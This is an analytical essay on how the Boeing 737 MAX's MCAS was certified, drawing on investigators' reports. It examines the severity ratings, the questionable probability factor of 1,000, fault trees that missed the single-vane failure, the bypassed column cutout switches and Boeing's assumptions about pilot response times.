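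Boeing's requirements document recorded that pilots in the motion simulator and engineers on the ground had reassessed the malfunction and left it at "major". KNKT explains why in its account of the certification. The pilots flew the low-speed malfunction up to the new limit and rated it only "minor". The high-speed malfunction had received the worse rating in 2012, so Boeing treated it as the critical case. Its limit and the shape of the aircraft had hardly changed, so the engineers judged that the earlier results still held. They did not simulate the three-second malfunction at low speed because they considered it less serious than a full command.

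The argument has some basis in physics, because the force on a tail surface grows with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, the surface must move about four times as far to produce the same force, so a command of 2.5 degrees at low speed could have no more effect than one of 0.65 degrees at high speed. But an aircraft with its nose down accelerates, and the stabilizer stays where MCAS has left it. As the speed rises, a stabilizer movement that the pilots could manage at low speed has a much stronger effect. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew cut off the trim motor with the stabilizer at 2.3 units, and the aircraft went on to exceed its maximum operating speed.

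KNKT contradicts itself about this reassessment. In its analysis and findings, it writes that Boeing simulated the malfunction only up to the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees and never up to 2.5. Elsewhere, it writes that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the simulator after the change. The NTSB supports this second version, which is more detailed and includes the "minor" rating, although it comes from Boeing's own documents and explanations. Neither version includes a test in which the pilots faced the larger command together with the alerts from a false sensor reading, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem.

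Boeing also did not simulate a series of commands. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the crew would trim out each movement. This assumption became far more important under the new limit. Starting from neutral, two uncorrected commands of 2.5 degrees would use up the stabilizer's nose-down travel, compared with seven of 0.6 degrees.

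A related flight demonstration did not test trim at the speed an MCAS failure could cause. The rules require an aircraft to handle acceptably after three seconds of unwanted trim at the normal rate. JATR found that Boeing had used the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which moved the stabilizer 0.6 degrees, although an MCAS failure could move it at 0.27 degrees per second.

### The analyses stopped at Revision C

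The MCAS requirements were part of the requirements for the speed trim system, which Boeing revised as the design changed. JATR traced the last three revisions. In Revision C, the lookup table that set the size of the software's commands had values only for high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, during its flight tests. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

Boeing's system safety assessment and its aircraft-level study of how failures combine both stopped at Revision C. JATR saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after that revision.

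This finding is compatible with Boeing's account that it re-evaluated the malfunction in 2016. KNKT concluded that Boeing had reviewed the functional hazard assessment after the change but had not updated all the documents that depended on it, including the safety assessment of the stabilizer. According to JATR, Boeing's reason was again that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds required no revision. Once Boeing had decided that the rating was still right, it did not go back to the failure analyses to see what else a stronger MCAS might affect.

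Boeing's record-keeping made such a check less likely. Its engineers recorded the assumptions behind the hazard assessment in internal "coordination sheets", separate from the database that held many of the requirements. JATR saw no clear mechanism for checking that the assumptions remained valid as the design developed. An engineer who changed a number in the lookup table would not automatically see that a severity rating depended on it.

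JATR also had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a design it had already chosen. For the speed trim system and the flight control computer, Boeing updated the assessments from the 737 NG. It did not appear to the panel to have used them to look for new hazards from MCAS or to design protections against those hazards. An assessment used this way can confirm that a design meets its targets, but it comes too late to influence the choice of sensors and limits.

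### The "hazardous" rating and the factor of 1,000

Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction "major" in the normal flight envelope but "hazardous" in the operational flight envelope. The probability of a hazardous malfunction must not exceed 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Under the rule KNKT describes, the hazardous rating should have required an FMEA and a fault tree.

JATR found that Boeing's safety assessment had met the limit with the help of a second probability. The assessment took the chance that an aircraft is flying in the operational envelope to be 1 in 1,000 and combined it with the chance of the failure:

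P(hazardous event) = P(unwanted MCAS command) × 1/1,000

To keep the result of the multiplication below the "hazardous" limit of 1 in 10 million, the unwanted command had only to be rarer than 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. The "major" rating already required 1 in 100,000, so the "hazardous" rating set no stricter target. A failure that just met the "major" limit would give a result of 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the "hazardous" limit.

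The 1-in-1,000 figure came from the FAA's guide to flight testing. In JATR's view, it is meant to help select the conditions in which test pilots should check how an aircraft handles. Using it to show that a failure is rare enough was not standard industry practice. The panel also found that Boeing had combined parts of several FAA circulars without any formal record of which parts applied. It thought the FAA should have put its agreement to this approach in writing.

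A borrowed figure might still be correct, so the multiplication needs a test of its own. Multiplying two probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. If one makes the other more likely, the second factor has to be the probability of being in the operational envelope *given* that MCAS has malfunctioned:

P(hazardous event) = P(unwanted MCAS command) × P(operational envelope, given an unwanted command)

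Independence is a fair assumption for the case Boeing simulated. Airline pilots rarely fly windup turns, and a broken vane does not cause them to start one. If the only hazard is an unwanted command during such a turn, 1 in 1,000 may even be too cautious.

The assumption fails if the malfunction itself takes the aircraft out of normal flight. An unwanted command during an ordinary climb pushes the nose down, and if the crew does not fully correct it, the aircraft descends and gains speed. Both accident aircraft were climbing after take-off when the first command came, and both ended in steep dives. In such cases the chance of leaving the normal envelope depends on how the crew handles the malfunction, not on the share of time that healthy aircraft spend outside the envelope.

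The effect on the result is large. This table assumes that unwanted commands occur at exactly the "major" limit of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour:

| Chance that the malfunction coincides with flight outside the normal envelope, or leads to it | Combined probability per flight hour | Compared with the "hazardous" limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | Ten times better |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | Just meets it |
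| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | Ten times too high |
| Certain | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times too high |

With a failure this frequent, the argument works only if crews keep the aircraft within the normal envelope at least 99 times out of 100. MCAS acted on a false reading on three flights, the two that crashed and the Lion Air flight the night before the first crash. Three flights are far too few to give a rate, and two of them involved the same faulty sensor, but they don't support the assumption that crews fail no more than 1 time in 100.

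A second difficulty is that the chance of a fault coinciding with flight in the operational envelope depends on how long the fault lasts. If an aircraft spends 3.6 seconds of every flight hour in the envelope, or one thousandth of the time, a momentary fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring during those seconds. But a vane that reads high for the rest of the flight will still be reading high whenever the aircraft next enters the envelope. The angle-of-attack faults on the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights did not clear.

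JATR made a similar but more general objection. It wrote that a failure's severity rating should take account of anything that makes the failure worse, including the crew's workload, multiple cockpit indications and how failures and flight envelopes affect each other.

The actual failure rate was probably much lower than 1 in 100,000. Boeing reported 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is about 1 per 10 million flight hours, which is close to the "hazardous" limit even without the factor of 1,000. The count may miss faults that did not set off the stick shaker, and KNKT estimated a rate ten times higher from the MAX's short service record, which contained a single failure. But even the lower rate would not have made the design acceptable if Boeing had recognised that the malfunction could destroy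 the aircraft. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 100 times stricter than for a hazardous one, and a single failure must not be able to cause it. The most damaging error was therefore the severity rating, followed by the doubtful multiplication.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new or novel, partly because a military tanker version of the Boeing 767 already had a function of the same name. JATR disagreed. It found important differences between the two versions in what they did and how Boeing had built them, and thought Boeing should have pointed MCAS out clearly to the FAA's technical staff. The comparison also weakened as the design developed. Revision C had only high-speed values, like the tanker, but the low-speed values in Revision D had no precedent in the tanker.

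The panel also considered MCAS's use of the stabilizer new. Aircraft normally move the stabilizer to trim, but MCAS moved it to change how the control column felt, a use that the regulations did not address. JATR believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have required an "issue paper", a document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle how an unusual design will comply with the rules. It thought that this work would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. JATR made this judgment after two crashes had shown the problem, but it is plausible because an issue paper would have required someone to examine the stabilizer and the elevator together.

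The FAA did know that MCAS existed and that Boeing had extended it. What each part of the agency knew depended on which briefings and documents it had received:

| Subject | What Boeing gave the FAA | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Larger commands at low speed | A briefing for flight-test staff before the certification flights, and an updated system description (KNKT) | An updated safety assessment of the stabilizer (KNKT) |
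| Purpose and design of MCAS | Descriptions spread over several documents, many of them revisions of 737 NG papers (JATR) | A clear account of the architecture, the inputs and the limits of authority (JATR) |
| Plans for showing compliance | Certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment (JATR) | The extension to low speeds and the role of MCAS near a stall (JATR) |
| Hazard ratings | A summary (JATR) | The detailed analysis and important assumptions, which stayed in Boeing's internal sheets (JATR) |

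The flight-test staff therefore knew about the larger commands, but the flight-controls specialists, who would have been best placed to question the safety assessment, may not have. KNKT blamed Boeing for not submitting the required documentation and the FAA for not supervising Boeing's certification work closely enough.

The FAA also received the hazard summary late, at the stage of the "type inspection authorization", which allows official certification flights to begin. KNKT dates this authorization to August 2016, five months after the increase in MCAS's authority and seven months before certification. According to JATR, that was much too late for the FAA to influence the design.

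A different group at the FAA, the Flight Standardization Board, decides what training pilots need for a new model. In March 2016, the same month it increased MCAS's authority, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and the list of differences from earlier 737s. Boeing argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed, but nobody recorded the reasons in formal minutes. KNKT found that the discussions had not considered the failure that later occurred on the Lion Air flight. Both the "major" rating and the decision about the manual rested on the belief that a crew could deal with an MCAS malfunction without knowing what MCAS was.

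Boeing employees did much of the approval work. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve documents and confirm compliance on its behalf. Other countries have similar systems, and JATR did not object to the extent of delegation itself, as long as the regulator stays involved. For the MAX, the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated these too.

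The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. Boeing's own certification organisation had about 1,500 people. JATR thought that the FAA engineers might be too few, and some of them too inexperienced, to review the documents that the agency kept for its own review. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The panel believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, the design would probably have been safer.

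JATR could not establish how the FAA chose which items to examine itself. Other authorities publish criteria, typically how critical an item is, how novel it is and what past experience suggests. MCAS would have looked like a low priority under these criteria, because Boeing had rated its malfunction "major" and regarded MCAS as a function it already used on another aircraft.

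## Why did the analysis miss the links between subsystems?

Boeing's engineers knew that an angle-of-attack vane could give a wrong reading, and they had worked out what this would do to the airspeed and altitude displays. They had also studied unwanted MCAS commands and faults inside the flight control computer. But these analyses were in separate documents, and nobody worked out all the effects that a wrong reading from one vane would have on an aircraft with MCAS.

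### One wrong reading

Each vane contains two resolvers, which convert its angle into electrical signals. One signal goes to a stall warning computer and the other to an air data unit, which calculates airspeed and altitude and passes the angle on to the flight control computer. On the Lion Air aircraft, both signals from the left vane were wrong, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor.

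The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. A false stall warning also makes the control column heavier to pull. This feature, called elevator feel shift, discourages pilots from raising the nose near a stall. The aviation blog Satcom Guru points out that a pilot countering a false MCAS command also has to pull against this extra force.

Meanwhile, the left air data unit was using the wrong angle in its calculations, so the captain's speed and altitude readings no longer matched the first officer's. This set off the IAS DISAGREE (airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE (altitude) alerts, and a warning light came on for the system that gives the column its feel. The flight control computer had also received the wrong angle, but MCAS could not act on it until the flaps were up.

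Some of these effects made others harder to recognise. Boeing had expected pilots to notice an unwanted MCAS command from signs such as the turning trim wheel and the heavier column. KNKT thought that the noise of the stick shaker could have kept the Lion Air crew from hearing the wheel. The false stall warning could also make the column heavier by itself.

An alert about the vanes might have helped the pilots connect the symptoms. The certified design included one, AOA DISAGREE, which appears when the two vanes' readings differ. However, a subcontractor had written the software so that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the aircraft entered service. When Boeing later reviewed the problem, it decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for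 the next update of the display software.

The missing alert also mattered to maintenance engineers, because Boeing's fault-finding manual had separate instructions for each message. For the airspeed and altitude alerts, engineers had to flush and test the air-pressure lines and look at the vanes, but not check the angles the vanes were reporting. Only the instructions for AOA DISAGREE included that check. KNKT concluded that the instructions for the other two alerts could not have led the engineers in Jakarta to the 21-degree error.

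### Who analysed which effect

Three system safety assessments dealt with parts of this sequence, and Boeing's single and multiple failure analysis was supposed to look across systems:

| Analysis | What it covered | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Air data safety assessment | False airspeed and altitude, rated "major" if only one side was wrong | Did not include the stall warning or MCAS |
| Autoflight safety assessment | False MCAS signals caused by faults in the flight control computer | Counted an angle as correct if the air data unit had marked it valid |
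| Stabilizer trim safety assessment | Unwanted MCAS commands, whatever their cause | Did not include the stick shaker, false displays or alerts |
| Single and multiple failure analysis | Combined failures of the vanes and air data | Did not include a single wrong vane, and Boeing did not update it for MCAS |

The stick shaker and the heavier column were part of the stall warning system. Satcom Guru presumes that Boeing left this system unchanged from the 737 NG, which would explain why the new air data assessment did not cover it.

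Much of the trouble came from what the air data unit counted as "valid". According to an NTSB review that Satcom Guru quotes from the Lion Air report, the unit could detect electrical faults in a vane, such as a broken circuit. It could not detect that a vane had jammed, bent or broken off, so it marked the resulting angle as valid and sent it on. The air data assessment's section on vane failures discussed only electrical faults. Neither accident involved an electrical fault. The Lion Air vane was out of calibration, and the Ethiopian one had probably broken off.

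Boeing did recognise elsewhere in the same assessment that a vane could give a misleading reading without anyone detecting it. Satcom Guru gives the declared rate of such failures as 1 in 100,000 per flight hour and estimates the actual rate at about 1 in 10 million. The air data engineers could accept the declared rate because a wrong reading on one side was only "major" for their system. The autoflight engineers relied on the air data unit for the quality of the reading. The remaining assessment, of the stabilizer trim, covered the surface that would move but left out the cause of the movement.

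JATR found no safety assessment that examined MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had reused its assumptions from the 737 NG about how crews would respond to a wrong angle-of-attack reading. Those assumptions were no longer valid in some conditions, because a wrong reading could now also cause MCAS to move the stabilizer. Boeing never did a full assessment of crew workload for this new combination of effects.

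The way Boeing divided the work made such a gap likely. Each team assessed the safety of the system it designed, and JATR could not establish whether an independent safety group coordinated the results. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how everything worked together. JATR did not object to this in itself, but pointed out that the pilots needed good information, and the descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents.

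### The worst-case error

The single and multiple failure analysis was the best chance to find the connection, because engineers used it to follow failures from one system into another. JATR found that Boeing had examined one vane scenario, in which the aircraft loses one vane's signal and the other vane gives a wrong reading. KNKT also mentions a scenario with wrong air data on both sides. In the worst case, the captain's, first officer's and standby instruments would all show different speeds and altitudes, and the crew would not know which to believe.

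Boeing considered this potentially catastrophic until the crew recognised the problem. But it required two independent failures, and Boeing calculated that the combination was rarer than one in a billion flight hours, so the design complied. (KNKT says in another passage that Boeing rated the combination "hazardous". It would have been rare enough under either rating.)

When Boeing added MCAS, its engineers did not redo the analysis, because the scenario already had the most severe rating possible.

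This reasoning overlooks probability. One scenario can stand in for another only if it is at least as severe *and* at least as likely. Losing one vane while the other is wrong is very severe, but it is also far rarer than a single wrong vane. Before MCAS this did no harm, because a single wrong vane had milder effects. The table uses Boeing's declared failure rate and, in the last column, the severity that the accidents revealed:

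| Failure | Probability per flight hour | Before MCAS | With MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vane wrong | 1 in 100,000 | Major, within the limit | Catastrophic, 10,000 times over the limit |
| One vane lost and the other wrong | Less than 1 in a billion | Catastrophic, within the limit | Catastrophic, within the limit |

MCAS changed only the top row, which Boeing had not analysed. Even if vanes failed as rarely as Satcom Guru estimates, the result would be 100 times the limit. The fail-safe principle would rule out the design anyway.

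JATR recommended that the FAA stop accepting one worst case as a substitute for the others. Manufacturers would have to take each input signal of a function, list the ways it can go wrong, and follow the effects through each phase of flight. This is more work, but MCAS had few inputs, and angle of attack was one of them.

The FAA also had little chance to spot the omission. Boeing treated the single and multiple failure analysis as an internal document and did not submit it for certification. During its own review of the 737-8, the European regulator had recommended that Boeing submit it.

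### The switch that used to stop runaway trim

On earlier 737s, pilots could stop a runaway stabilizer without first working out what was wrong. If the trim ran nose-down, they would naturally pull the column back, and this tripped a switch that interrupted the trim. Another switch did the same for nose-up trim when the pilot pushed. According to Satcom Guru, Boeing had used these column cutout switches since the 707 and kept them on the 727, 737, 747, 757 and 767. (They are separate from the two stabilizer cutout switches that the crew moves by hand.)

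The column switch also limited how far out of trim the aircraft could get. If the switch trips when the column is halfway back, for example, the trim stops while the pilot still has half the column's travel left, whatever caused the runaway and however fast the stabilizer was moving.

MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling back on the control column, so Boeing had the flight control computer bypass the switch that normally stops nose-down trim when a pilot pulls back. The bypass lasted as long as MCAS was active. MCAS trimmed at 0.27 degrees per second, three times as fast as the autopilot moves the stabilizer with the flaps up.

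The Lion Air recording gives a rough idea of what the bypass cost. KNKT found that the captain of flight 610 pulled back less than two seconds after the first MCAS command began. If the switch had worked and the pull had been long enough to trip it, the stabilizer would have moved about half a degree:

2 seconds × 0.27 degrees per second = 0.54 degrees

Instead it ran for about ten seconds and moved 2.3 degrees.

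Pilots could still stop MCAS with the electric trim switches, but they now had to both pull the column and trim in the few seconds that Boeing's assessment had allowed for a response. After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a message describing the speed and size of MCAS commands and two ways to stop them. Satcom Guru notes that Boeing did not mention that pulling the column would no longer stop them.

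Satcom Guru argues that bypassing the column switches should by itself have led Boeing to rate an MCAS malfunction "hazardous". The 737's speed trim system, which MCAS extended, had only a single channel, but the column switches limited its malfunctions. On the 757 and 747-400, the equivalent system had two sets of inputs and two processors, as well as working column switches. MCAS kept the single channel but bypassed the switches that had made it tolerable. The blogger is writing with hindsight, but Boeing's engineers could have made the same comparison before the accidents because it involves only designs the company already had.

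### Two fault trees that missed the accident

Boeing's engineers noticed that the bypass created a new danger. According to the autoflight assessment, MCAS introduced new ways for the stabilizer to run away that the column switches could not stop, and Boeing added them to a fault tree. *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) shows parts of this tree and of another for misleading air data.

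In simplified form, the branch for a runaway stabilizer looks like this:

- An autoflight malfunction at low altitude puts the aircraft on an unsafe flight path (catastrophic).
  - The autopilot malfunctions in pitch (one of four possible causes).
    - The stabilizer runs away or oscillates, and the column cutout does not stop it (one of eight possible causes). This requires both of the following:
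      - The stabilizer trim runs away undetected.
      - The column cutout fails to interrupt it. One possible reason is a false MCAS signal from the flight control computer, caused by an input failure. The probability is less than 1 in a billion.

The box for an input failure that causes a false MCAS signal can't describe the accidents, although its label seems to. Boeing's declared rate for a wrong vane was 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and a wrong vane needed no second equipment failure to activate MCAS. If the box had included wrong vanes, its probability could not have been 10,000 times lower than that rate. Satcom Guru interprets that probability as covering only corruption within the computer itself, with any angle marked valid counted as correct. On both accident flights, the computer was working properly.

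The tree also omits a common cause of two events that it requires to occur together. A high reading from one vane made MCAS move the stabilizer and bypass the column switch at the same time.

The air data tree does include a wrong vane:

- Both the left and right air data units give misleading airspeed or altitude. This requires both of the following:
  - The left unit is misleading, for example because of its vane.
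  - The right unit is misleading.

The original version had a mistake lower down, where it counted a failure of the left vane only if the vane gave a wrong reading and the warning for its heater also failed. That combination might make sense for a vane that has iced up, but a bent or badly calibrated vane can give a wrong reading while its heater works. Boeing told the NTSB about the error in 2019, and on 28 June that year it issued a revision that counts a wrong reading alone as a failure. Rose's slide shows the corrected logic.

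The correction greatly increased the probability of the left-hand branch, but the tree still did not describe the accidents. Its top event requires misleading data on both the left and right sides, and the right side was working on both flights. The tree also does not include MCAS.

KNKT's statement that Boeing drew no specific fault tree for uncommanded MCAS is consistent with Rose's slides. A false MCAS signal appears several levels down in a tree about autoflight malfunctions, as one reason why the column switch might not work. No tree has an unwanted MCAS command at the top, with all its possible causes below. Boeing left that tree out because of the "major" rating for normal flight, and relied on the disputed factor of 1,000 to leave it out for the "hazardous" rating too.

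A tree that did represent the accidents would need only a few elements, which can be written as a multiplication:

P(loss of control) ≈ P(high reading from the vane in use) × P(flaps up in manual flight, given that reading) × P(crew does not restore the trim, given all the other effects)

The middle term describes ordinary flying and may be close to 1, so the result depends mainly on one equipment failure and the crew's response. If the equipment fails at Boeing's declared rate of 1 in 100,000, crews could fail no more than 1 time in 10,000 to meet the limit of one in a billion, while also dealing with a stick shaker and false instrument readings. A reviewer who saw this calculation would have had good reason to ask for a second sensor.

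Rose argues that the analysis missed these links because the usual methods concentrate on failures and give little guidance on dangerous combinations of a failure with behaviour that engineers intended. MCAS was working as Boeing had designed it, so there was no MCAS failure to include in the fault trees. Rose adds that the methods deal poorly with repeated actions and timing. The trees support this, since neither shows MCAS starting again five seconds after the pilot stops trimming.

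Rose was speaking at a workshop on a competing approach, and the criticism applies more strongly to how Boeing used fault trees than to the method itself. An analyst can include normal behaviour in a fault tree, as the multiplication above does. But the method does not prompt the analyst to look for it, and in this case the analysts had divided the aircraft into systems before they began.

### The rule for changed aircraft

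Boeing certified the MAX as a modified version of the earlier 737. The US Changed Product Rule (14 CFR 21.101) generally requires the manufacturer of a modified aircraft to show that the changes, and the areas they affect, meet current requirements. Unaffected areas can keep their earlier approval. Other exceptions apply, for example where meeting the latest requirement would be impractical or add little to safety.

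The angle-of-attack system on the MAX was the same as on the 737 NG. JATR observed that none of the changes, including MCAS, had affected it, so it was outside the area that the rule required Boeing to examine. Excluding it makes sense only if one ignores the flow of information from the vane through the air data unit and the flight control computer to the stabilizer. Because of that flow, adding MCAS changed the consequences of a vane error even though the vanes stayed the same.

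JATR therefore recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change". Boeing would then have had to list the systems that supplied information to MCAS and consider what would happen if each one gave wrong information. A broader reading of the existing rule might also have required this, since adding MCAS affected how serious a vane failure would be. But the rule and its guidance did not clearly define "affect", and JATR found that FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule.

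The wider wording would not have guaranteed a better result. The air data assessment covered only electrical vane failures, so a second review using the same list would have missed the same problem. The limits of "areas affecting a change" are also hard to define on an aircraft whose systems share so much data. JATR also made a stronger proposal, which was to treat the whole aircraft as affected until the manufacturer showed otherwise. The panel believed the rule was originally supposed to work this way. In practice, Boeing had presented each change and its affected areas separately, requirement by requirement.

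The cockpit analysis had similar boundaries. A newer regulation requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use each piece of cockpit equipment, alone and in combination with other equipment. Boeing applied it to only part of the MAX and did not identify MCAS as having to comply, so nobody designed tests of how MCAS would affect crews.

The FAA asked Boeing about the combined effect of all the differences between the NG and the MAX, which it thought might require more pilot training than Boeing planned. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require it to consider cumulative effects and that it had not done so for earlier modified aircraft. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016, two months before Boeing increased the authority of MCAS.

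JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule as it stood. The process worked well for separate changes, but not for their cumulative effects or for interactions between systems. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure drew a harsher conclusion in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), arguing that if an aircraft could comply with the regulations and still crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system itself was "fundamentally flawed". The certification evidence alone cannot support that conclusion, because the rule allowed Boeing to leave out the vanes but did not prevent it from examining them.

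### The warnings Boeing had

Boeing had evidence before the accidents that vanes fail. Its 17-year record of the 737 included 25 stick-shaker activations, all during or shortly after take-off, and KNKT argues that these should have led Boeing to foresee and assess such failures.

KNKT's report lists 27 stick-shaker events on 737s between 2001 and 2018. The crew returned to the departure airport in 18 of them, diverted in three and continued to their destination in five. The outcome of the remaining one is unknown. One of the five was the Lion Air flight on the night before the first crash. Satcom Guru counts 30 false high readings across several Boeing models, with no significant incident until the MAX.

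Almost all of the flights in this record were on aircraft without MCAS, where the crew had to deal with the noise and the wrong displays but not with a stabilizer that kept moving nose-down. The record was therefore good evidence of how often vanes fail, but not of how dangerous a failure would be on the MAX. Even so, it could easily have reassured Boeing, because it suggested that crews coped well with a false stall warning.

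In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later concluded that it was. At the time, MCAS still had its original limit of 0.6 degrees and a "major" rating, which, as KNKT notes, did not require a second sensor. An engineer could therefore have answered "yes" and still considered the design acceptable. The vulnerability became much more serious in 2016, when Boeing raised the limit.

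## How well did the assumptions about pilots hold?

In Boeing's design, one wrong vane reading could set off MCAS. Boeing could accept this because it counted on the pilots to correct the result. It relied on a set of assumptions about flight crews rather than an estimate of how often they would fail. Boeing told the NTSB that it uses these assumptions when assessing the flight controls of all its models.

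### Where the assumptions came from

Boeing named four assumptions, and each has some basis in FAA rules or guidance:

1. Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure. This resembles 14 CFR 25.672, a regulation on automatic flight-control systems. Under that rule, pilots must be able to counteract a failure at first either by switching the system off or by moving the controls "in the normal sense".
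2. Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength. The same regulation sets this condition.
3. Pilots act immediately to remove heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions. Boeing took this almost word for word from AC 25-7C, the FAA's guide to flight testing.
4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised. The FAA's 1988 circular on safety assessment let manufacturers count on correct crew action, partly on condition that their systems and warnings kept crew errors to a minimum.

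KNKT and the NTSB both found these assumptions consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. But the regulation on automatic systems requires a manufacturer to show that an ordinary pilot can counteract the failure, and Boeing used some of the same wording as a starting assumption for its assessment. Simulator tests could still have proved that assumption wrong, but only if the pilots had faced the failure as it would occur in service.

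The flight-test guide's sentence about re-trimming had an even narrower purpose, which was to explain why heavy column forces after a failure count as short-term. The rules allow up to 75 pounds for a short time with both hands, but only 10 pounds for a long time, and the guide treats the heavy forces as short-term because the pilot will soon trim them away. It gives no evidence about how quickly or completely pilots re-trim. On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots pulled with an average of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes.

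### One second to notice, three to react

FAA guidance often allows a pilot 1 second to recognise a malfunction and another 3 seconds to start responding. These figures are instructions for test flights, in which pilots know what is about to fail and wait before recovering to imitate a pilot who does not know. JATR found that manufacturers seemed to have turned these instructions into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds. A manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second, so nobody had to show that 1 second was long enough.

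In 4 seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees, less than half of a full command.

JATR found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The 3-second allowance goes back at least to guidance on autopilots from 1968, when crews constantly watched what the autopilot was doing. Automation has since become more reliable, so crews have less reason to watch it closely, and a modern system can hide a failure for some time. In several FAA studies, pilots of small private aircraft took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. Those pilots had less training than airline crews, so their times are only a rough guide.

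A better comparison is a 2013 experiment that JATR also cites. Steve Casner of NASA and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented in the form they knew from training, but they had much more difficulty applying what they had learned when emergencies came unexpectedly. JATR adds that even when the pilots expected the emergency, they took substantially longer to recognize it and react than the FAA's figures.

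Eighteen pilots are too few to measure a failure rate. Even if all 18 had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than 1 pilot in 100 fails, a manufacturer would need about 300 pilots in a row without a failure. The experiment's comparison of expected and unexpected emergencies is more useful, because it suggests that success in a scheduled test may not carry over to an ordinary flight. A study published by EASA, the European aviation regulator, similarly describes how startled pilots may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

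In November 2012, two Boeing employees discussed a simulator session in which a company test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation. The pilot found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. One employee asked whether pilots who knew about the system and had trained in it would respond quickly enough. The other had reacted faster in a session of his or her own, but answered that the question needed more analysis. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports these details. Boeing later decided that pilots could respond within 4 seconds, which helped to justify the "major" rating. It did not tell the FAA about the test pilot's slow response, and no specific rule required it to.

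In 2012, MCAS was limited to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, which would have taken just over 2 seconds. If the simulated stabilizer moved for the full 10 seconds, it moved about 2.7 degrees, slightly more than the limit Boeing adopted in 2016. The test may therefore have been too severe for the 2012 design but about right for the design that entered service.

One slow response does not show how often pilots would be slow. But this one came from a professional test pilot in a session about malfunctions, and airline pilots would have less reason to expect a malfunction. The employee's question was also about pilots who knew about MCAS. Boeing later left MCAS out of the manual and the training, so the pilots who had to respond lacked that knowledge too.

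### What the crews did

KNKT found that the captain of Lion Air 610 pulled the column back within 2 seconds of the first MCAS command but did not use the electric trim until the command ended. He trimmed 8 seconds after the second activation began, and took more than 3 seconds to trim at later ones. The crew on the previous night's flight had also responded to the first command within 2 to 3 seconds.

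Both crews therefore reacted within the time the guidance allowed. But pulling back on the column did not stop the stabilizer, because the column switch was bypassed, and the pilots took longer to use the trim. KNKT considered this delay understandable, since the pilots were reacting to a heavy column and had already countered it by pulling.

Recognising a runaway stabilizer took longer still. The crew that landed safely had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, but still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and went through 12 MCAS activations, before using the cutout switches. That is 55 times the 4 seconds Boeing had assumed. The crew of flight 610 never identified the problem.

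According to KNKT, an MCAS malfunction did not look like a typical runaway stabilizer, which keeps moving. MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed against it, then stayed inactive for five seconds. Pilots could also mistake it for the speed trim system, which normally moves the stabilizer automatically in manual flight. Pilots had memorized the runaway procedure for the 737 NG, but MAX training did not repeat it.

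By the end of flight 610, the first officer was pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force and could not hold altitude. KNKT rejected Boeing's view that the column alone would be enough, because short trim inputs had let the stabilizer move further out of position with each command.

The Ethiopian crew came closer to what Boeing expected. They used the cutout switches in less than a minute, after only two activations. But the aircraft was still far out of trim, and cutting the power took away the easiest way to recover, leaving them only the hand wheel. JATR warned that the wheel becomes harder to turn as the speed and the trim error increase. It thought the runaway procedure needed to put more emphasis on restoring the trim electrically before using the cutout switches.

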